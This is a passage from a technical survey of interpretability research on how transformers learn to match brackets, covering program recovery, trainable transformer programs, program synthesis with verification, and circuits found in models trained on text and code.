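The link between generalising and yielding a program is close but not perfect. Huang and colleagues trained ten more models from different random starts on each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had succeeded. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups differed. On the interleaved strings, two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. On copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

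A model that fails on long inputs may also be hard to match with a program simply because its mistakes are erratic. To check this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on longer ones, and required a program to match them only on the shorter inputs. They then recovered programs for three of the six, so erratic mistakes explain some of the failures but not others.

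### The four-line program for Dyck-(1, 4)

The shortest bracket program came from a one-layer model with two heads, trained to list the legal next symbols after every prefix. In simplified notation, its four lines are:

```
1. shares = uniform average of the symbols read so far
2. scores = MLP(shares)
3. pass the scores on unchanged
4. call a symbol legal if its score is positive
```

Line 1 needs no `select` because the attention is uniform. This line gives each symbol's share of the prefix, and the MLP in line 2 does the remaining computation.

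No primitive fitted line 2, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from sample inputs. An opening bracket is legal if the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is less than four times the number of start symbols. A closing bracket is legal if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the string may end if the two numbers are equal.

| Prefix after the start symbol | Start | ( | ) | Legal next |
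|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | ( or end |
| (( | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | ( or ) |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | ) |
| (((() | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | ( or ) |
| (((()))) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | ( or end |

This is essentially the first layer of the hand-written counter for Dyck-1. The model lacks the counter's second layer, which collects errors, because it was trained only on correct strings. The start symbol, which the counter lacks, makes the depth limit possible because its share gives the size of a single bracket's share at the current length.

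The program does not show whether the model subtracts in attention or in the MLP. The hand-written counter gives the two brackets the values +1 and −1, so its attention step outputs the difference. D-RASP absorbs the value matrix into the function in line 2, so a model that subtracts in the MLP would produce the same four lines.

The rule that people read off line 2 is correct for strings of any length, but the learned function itself may not be. In principle, three weighted sums of the shares would be enough, with a symbol counting as legal if its sum is positive:

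```
"("   3.5 · start − open + close   =  (3.5 − depth) / (i + 1)
")"   open − close − 0.5 · start   =  (depth − 0.5) / (i + 1)
end   0.5 · start − open + close   =  (0.5 − depth) / (i + 1)
```

Here i is the number of brackets read. The signs are right at every length, but after 149 brackets a sum can be as small as 0.003. A constant of 0.01 left over from training would be enough to change the answer. The model got 98.3% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols right, and the comparison with the program covers only strings of up to 150 symbols.

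### Depth limits of 2, 12 and 3

| Language | Layers, heads, width | Accuracy at 101–150 symbols | Lines in program | Final agreement with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1, 2) | 1, 1, 16 | 100% | 9 | 100% |
| Dyck-(1, 3) | 1, 1, 16 | 100% | none recovered | – |
| Dyck-(1, 4) | 1, 2, 256 | 98.3% | 4 | 99% |
| Dyck-(1, 12) | 4, 2, 256 | 97.4% | 14 | 99% |

In the programs for depths 2 and 12, some of the attention gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights. An MLP can learn to correct for this and still recover the depth. For example, if an opening bracket gets twice the weight of any other symbol, the attention shares after "(()" are 4/6 for "(", 1/6 for ")" and 1/6 for the start symbol. Halving the first share and subtracting the second leaves 1/6, which equals the start symbol's share, so the depth is 1. Huang and colleagues connect the unequal weights to the work of Wen and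 colleagues, and note that these weights may eventually hurt accuracy on very long strings.

The program for depth 12 is messier. One head computes plain shares, the other computes weighted shares, and each feeds its own MLP function. After a single "(", the function fed by the plain shares wrongly lowers the score for another "(", and the function fed by the weighted shares raises it again. The latter function also raises the score for ending the string as the string gets longer, although length doesn't affect whether a bracket string may end. This model counts, but it also seems to use a rule of thumb that no one would put into a hand-built network.

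The model for depth 3 was perfect at every length tested, but it failed at the start of the procedure because replacing the normalisation with a constant changed its behaviour too much. A counting program for depth 3 exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the rule above gives one. The model may count with the help of normalisation, or it may do something else.

The same test would exclude some of the best-understood constructions. The Dyck-1 network of Yang and Chiang uses normalisation to amplify a signal that shrinks with position, and the depth-matching network uses it to cancel a division by i. Neither network would work if a constant replaced normalisation, so a trained model that implemented either design would count as a failure of recovery.

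### How much a recovered program proves

In languages with one bracket type, the model never has to identify which type of bracket is open. The recovered programs are strong evidence that trained transformers can solve these languages by counting, but they don't show how a model with several types identifies the last unclosed bracket. The copying program shows that D-RASP can express retrieval, so a similar experiment on Dyck-(20, 10) seems possible if the models pass the normalisation test.

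Pruning finds a set of parts sufficient to reproduce the outputs, but the model may also contain a second mechanism that does the same job, and pruning for brevity would tend to delete it. The results are at least fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run that met the 90% criterion gave the same program. In 17 of the 21, each run's set of parts either contained the published one or was contained in it.

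A program may also make the model look more familiar than it is, because people wrote the library of primitives. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs, so most of the code consists of learned matrices and functions that people have to interpret. The same concern applies to these interpretations, including the one for line 2 of the depth-4 program, which contains all of that program's logic. Huang and colleagues reply that the primitives only save effort. Pruning does most of the shortening, and the remaining matrices are usually readable because their rows and columns stand for symbols or positions.

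They also respond to the objection that the method fails on many models. They argue that a model that does not generalise probably has no short program inside it, so a failed recovery is a finding about the model, not a defect of the method. They concede that the method can miss an existing program, for instance when the model needs real normalisation, but consider this uncommon. That is fair for the algorithmic tasks but harder to accept for the formal languages, where recovery failed for this reason on 5 of the 14 models that generalised.

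### Training transformers that convert into code

Another way to get a program is to restrict the transformer before training it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a network that can be converted directly into Python. Each attention head and MLP writes its result to its own coordinates, as in a compiled Tracr model, and reads only certain variables. An attention head follows a lookup rule that assigns one key value to each query value, such as "position 5 reads position 4". Some heads copy a value from the nearest match, or from the start symbol if there is no match, while others count the matches.

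Gradient descent cannot adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly. Training therefore assigns each option a probability and gradually sharpens the probabilities until one option dominates. The finished network keeps the most likely option for each choice. Only the last step, which adds up scores for the possible answers, still uses real-valued weights.

For bracket languages, Friedman and colleagues found a learned solution that looks quite unlike the hand-built ones. It copies the previous symbol to each position, checks whether the two neighbours form an illegal pair, and passes any error on to later positions. This check catches "(]" but would miss "([]]", in which every neighbouring pair is legal, so the rest of the program has to handle such strings.

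Automatic removal of unnecessary code shortened the best Dyck-1 program from 9,975 lines to 892, and the best Dyck-2 program from 5,406 to 733. Every line is ordinary Python that a programmer can run and debug, but the programs are still too long for anyone to understand the algorithm at a glance.

The restricted networks are also hard to train. Friedman and colleagues' architecture can express a short program for reversing a string, but training did not find it. To test why, they set some of the model's parts by hand. With nothing set by hand, the models got about 24% of symbols right. With every attention rule and every choice of input set by hand, three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When they left only the second head's lookup rule to training, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%. Gradient descent again missed a solution that existed, although the restrictions may be part of the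 reason.

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks again and scored whole sequences as well as single symbols. Their best Dyck-1 model got 99.89% of symbols and 98.60% of whole sequences right. For Dyck-2 the figures were 99.35% and 95.75%, and increasing the depth to six layers raised whole-sequence accuracy only to 96.50%.

Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find an error that testing had missed. One program, which was meant to replace each symbol with the number of times it occurs, scored 100% on its test set, but an automatic checker found that it answered 6 for an input of seven 4s. The code counted to seven correctly, but no training example had 7 as an answer, so 7 was not among the possible outputs. After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs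 of up to seven symbols.

### Searching for a program without a transformer

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search for a C-RASP program that fits labelled examples, without using a transformer. The search starts from an initial program and changes one rule at a time. Each candidate gets a penalty of 1,000 for every misclassified string and smaller penalties for length and unused rules. The search always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. It accepts worse programs less often as it goes on, apart from periodic resets.

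Jiang and colleagues also translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for control software that already has powerful checking tools. A checker can try to prove that two programs accept the same strings at every length, or find a string that only one accepts. No algorithm can settle this question for all C-RASP programs, but the checker often can. Given a correct reference program, they alternate between searching for a program and checking it against the reference, and add each counterexample to the training examples.

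| Language | Correct on training examples | Correct on test examples | Proved equivalent to the reference within 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 99.75% | 99.5% | yes, after 21 rounds |
| Dyck-(1, 2) | 99.75% | 100% | yes, after 27 rounds |
| Dyck-(1, 3) | 99.00% | 98.01% | no |
| Dyck-(1, 12) | 99.75% | 98.01% | no |

The two accuracy columns come from searches that used only the examples. For depth 2, the search produced a program that was right on every test string but wrong on some training strings, another case of an incorrect program with a perfect test score. The proofs remove the uncertainty about whether a program is correct, but they need a correct program to compare it with, and there is none for a trained transformer.

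A synthesised program, much like a hand-built network, can serve as a hypothesis about a trained model. It provides no information about the model's weights, because the search never uses them. An unsuccessful search also does little to show that no correct program exists. At depth 3, the search found no correct program in five minutes, even though such a program needs to check for only one more kind of error than the seven-line program for Dyck-1: a position where the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by more than three.

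## Bracket matching in models trained on text and code

Most of the trained networks discussed so far were trained almost entirely on artificial strings, so training mainly rewarded matching brackets. In English prose or Python, brackets are a small share of the symbols, so training penalizes a model little for handling them badly. The model also receives text as tokens, chunks that can contain several brackets, and the surrounding words often indicate where a bracket will close. Even so, researchers have found parts of such models that resemble parts of the hand-built networks.

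### Bracket heads in a small text model

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. The model has eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the same design and reports that it has 3 million parameters.

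To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with the output's average over the data, a method called mean ablation. From 100,000 samples, they picked the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most and used an automatic rule to sort them by pattern type. A token counted as a "Dyck pattern" if it contained a closing bracket whose opening bracket appeared earlier in the text and everything between the two was correctly nested. They also counted quotation marks, the asterisks that mark bold type, and word pairs such as "neither … nor" as brackets.

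| Head | Layer | Tokens that were Dyck patterns | Speciality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | second | 98% | brackets, quotation marks and other symbols |
| 1:3 | second | 43.2% | word pairs |
| 0:7 | first | 23.4% | much the same tokens as 1:5 |

The two second-layer heads attended mainly to the matching opening bracket, while the first-layer head spread its attention more widely. The depth-matching network splits the work between its layers in the same way. But this model can't contain that network as written, because it has no MLP and therefore no obvious way to turn an averaged depth into a direction.

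Head 1:5 may simply have memorised pairs, so that an earlier "(" makes ")" more likely. This would be enough for brackets that are not nested, so the researchers also tested sentences with nested brackets. They ablated five first-layer heads, but let the change reach only head 1:5. By the end of training, this increased the error on nested brackets and had little effect on the others. So when brackets are nested, head 1:5 depends on something the first layer provides. The experiment does not show whether that is depth. If the sentences contained only round brackets, as their description suggests, a count would be enough.

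The first-layer heads took on this role during training. After 8,500 of 50,000 steps, head 0:7 was still helping to complete words such as "transactions". The researchers noticed the change using the refined local learning coefficient, which estimates how much information it takes to specify a head's weights. At the end of training, second-layer heads that match brackets or continue repeated phrases tended to have lower values than heads that had memorised many set phrases, as expected if they follow a simpler rule.

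Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural text. They mention the RASP program that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav wrote for Dyck languages, but say they did not examine how it relates to the attention heads they studied. The heads therefore resemble a hand-built construction only in where they attend.

### Choosing how many parentheses to close

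The task is different in code, where one token can close several brackets. The line `print(str(str(454` needs three closing parentheses, and many models have a single token for ")))". They also have tokens for one, two and four, so they have to choose the right number in one step. This requires knowing the depth, but not the type of the last unclosed bracket.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave this task to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had a comment such as "#print the string 454" followed by an unfinished line of code.

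| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Accuracy was 99% or 100% on one and two parentheses. No GPT-2 model ever chose the token for four parentheses. A model could write "))" twice instead, but the paper reports that models that start with the wrong token rarely recover. The prompts for each number of parentheses differ only in a three-digit number, so each score mostly depends on whether a model can handle one line of code. That may be why GPT-2 XL scored 0% on three parentheses while the much smaller GPT-2 Small scored 49%.

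To explain the errors, Rai and colleagues examined individual attention heads and MLP neurons. They multiplied each component's output by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens it made more likely. They counted a component as right if it favoured the correct token over the other three. If it was right at least 70% of the time for more than one number of parentheses, they called its mechanism sound. They called less reliable mechanisms faulty.

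Most of the accurate components worked for only one number. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 passed the 70% threshold for one number, six for two, and one for all four. The head that passed for all four, head 0 in layer 30, was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%.

An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number. It can therefore rank the four closing-parenthesis tokens only in one order or its reverse, so at most two of them can come first. One CodeLlama neuron has an average multiplier of −1.04 when the code needs one parenthesis, which favours ")". When the code needs four, the average is +1.29, which favours "))))" but also raises ")))". The model's prediction is the sum of many such imprecise contributions, and sometimes the wrong token gets the highest total.

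If that is the cause, strengthening the reliable heads should correct the errors. The researchers multiplied the outputs of the best heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads strengthened, GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Strengthening only MLP neurons helped little, particularly in the smaller models. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads were each enough.

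Strengthening 20 heads did not damage general coding ability much. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, and Llama2's rose from 11.58% to 17.07%.

GPT-2 XL therefore already had the information it needed and failed because of how it combined its components. A hand-built network cannot fail in this way, because its builder gives each part one job and leaves out everything else. But the experiment does not show that the reliable heads track nesting. No parenthesis closes before the end of any prompt, so counting either the "(" symbols or the occurrences of "str" gives the answer. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit of strengthening heads.

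### Errors with nine to eleven open parentheses

Three of the same researchers, Miller, Rai and Yao, had already tested CodeLlama on more varied prompts in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025). They used 168 lines of code with 2 to 12 opening parentheses and calls to `str`, `list` or `set`. In some prompts, several parentheses were already closed, so the model needed the difference between the number of opening parentheses and the number of closing ones.

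| Parentheses needed | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 56 | 100% |
| Three | 84 | 76.2% |
| Four | 28 | 100% |

Oddly, the model did worse on the three-parenthesis prompts than on the four-parenthesis ones. All 20 errors came in prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, and no prompt in the four-parenthesis group had more than eight. Miller and colleagues suggest that larger numbers are harder to count and subtract. A model that counts by averaging would have this weakness, because the difference between neighbouring depths shrinks as the prompt gets longer. But programmers rarely nest nine calls, so the model may instead have seen too few examples.

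The reliable head in layer 30 also stood out in this study, along with head 24 in layer 27. The two heads have similar attention patterns, but the one in layer 27 always favours "))", which helps when the correct number of closing brackets is two and hurts when it is three or four. A researcher who saw only the attention patterns would have explained both heads the same way.

The two papers describe the layer-30 head's attention differently. Miller and colleagues say it attends mostly to the innermost unclosed function call, which would be the second `str` in `print(str(str(454`. Rai and colleagues say it attends mainly to the first unclosed function name, which most naturally means `print`. Only the innermost call corresponds to the last unclosed bracket. If the head reads from that position, and the vector there holds the bracket's depth, then the head has the number of closing parentheses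 needed, which is three for a bracket at depth 3. Blocking attention to each position in turn would show which one the model uses.

### A counting circuit in a weight-sparse model

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, describes a much closer match to a hand-written network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

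One task was to close a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of "[" sets three coordinates that mark it as an opening bracket.
2. A head in the second layer of the circuit's description, numbered 2 in the model, has queries close to zero and constant keys. Its attention is therefore uniform, and it writes the average of the bracket marker over the text so far.
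3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head contributes to "]]", and otherwise almost all its attention goes to an "attention sink", which adds nothing to the output.

Step 2 is essentially how the hand-written counter begins, so it has the same shrinking signal. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

| Text so far | "[" tokens | All tokens | Average |
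|---|---|---|---|
| short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.15 separates the two short lists but misclassifies the long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then found that the full model wrongly output "]" for long nested lists.

The program that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues recovered for Dyck-(1, 4) adjusts for sequence length using the start symbol's share. The sparse model's circuit instead uses a fixed threshold, which works only for a limited range of lengths.

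The circuit counts opening brackets but, unlike the hand-written counter, doesn't subtract closing ones. When the researchers put the comment "# Don't get distracted: [" before a flat list, the model wrongly answered "]]". If their description is complete, an earlier closed list should also raise the average.

The same project found that another model uses retrieval to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. So training on code can produce counting or retrieval, depending on what the task requires.

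Gradient descent found these circuits without a target program, whereas other researchers had trained networks to imitate compiled code. But the sparsity constraint favors calculations with few connections, and averaging one marker is about as simple as a calculation can be. An ordinary model might spread the same count over many coordinates or use a different method. In ordinary models that were equally accurate on the training text, the smallest circuits were about 16 times larger.

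Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones by training maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's answer changed as expected. They report such tests for quotation marks and for the end of a `while` line, but not for counting brackets. They also chose the bracket circuit partly because it looked simple, and they simplified it further by hand. They removed a head in the next layer that did much the same calculation, then rescaled the remaining signal to compensate.

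### Tokens, local cues and duplicate mechanisms

In a Dyck language, each symbol is one bracket and changes the depth by one, but a real token can contain several brackets. In the cancelling network, a closing bracket subtracts its partner's vector, so the token ")))", which has three partners at three depths, would have to subtract three vectors. A token can also hint at where its bracket falls in a list. In the models of Gao and colleagues, "]," is a single token, so a plain "]" is unlikely to end any row of a nested list except the last.

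Bracket depth is often easy to guess in real code because most code is only shallowly nested. Jiang labelled each token in a set of Python functions with its bracket depth and probed Pythia-160M after fine-tuning. The probe was already 85.9% accurate at the input layer, before the model had compared any positions, so a high final score alone would have been weak evidence that the model tracks nesting. Accuracy came within one point of its maximum about halfway through the layers, which shows that processing after the input layer did add information.

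Even similar models may distribute bracket matching differently across their attention heads. *SMolLM* (2026) examined two small models that write molecules as strings, in which brackets mark branches. Each model applies a single block of four attention heads eight times. In the larger model, removing one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In the smaller one, the most important head varied between training runs, and in one run no single head mattered much.

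A head may also be the wrong unit to compare with a hand-built network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of an ordinary 67-million-parameter language model into small pieces, chosen so that each input needs only a few. Bracket closing is one of its two detailed case studies. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads. If a model uses several heads together to find the last unclosed bracket, ablating one head at a time could miss the mechanism, even if those heads jointly do what a single head does in the hand-built network.
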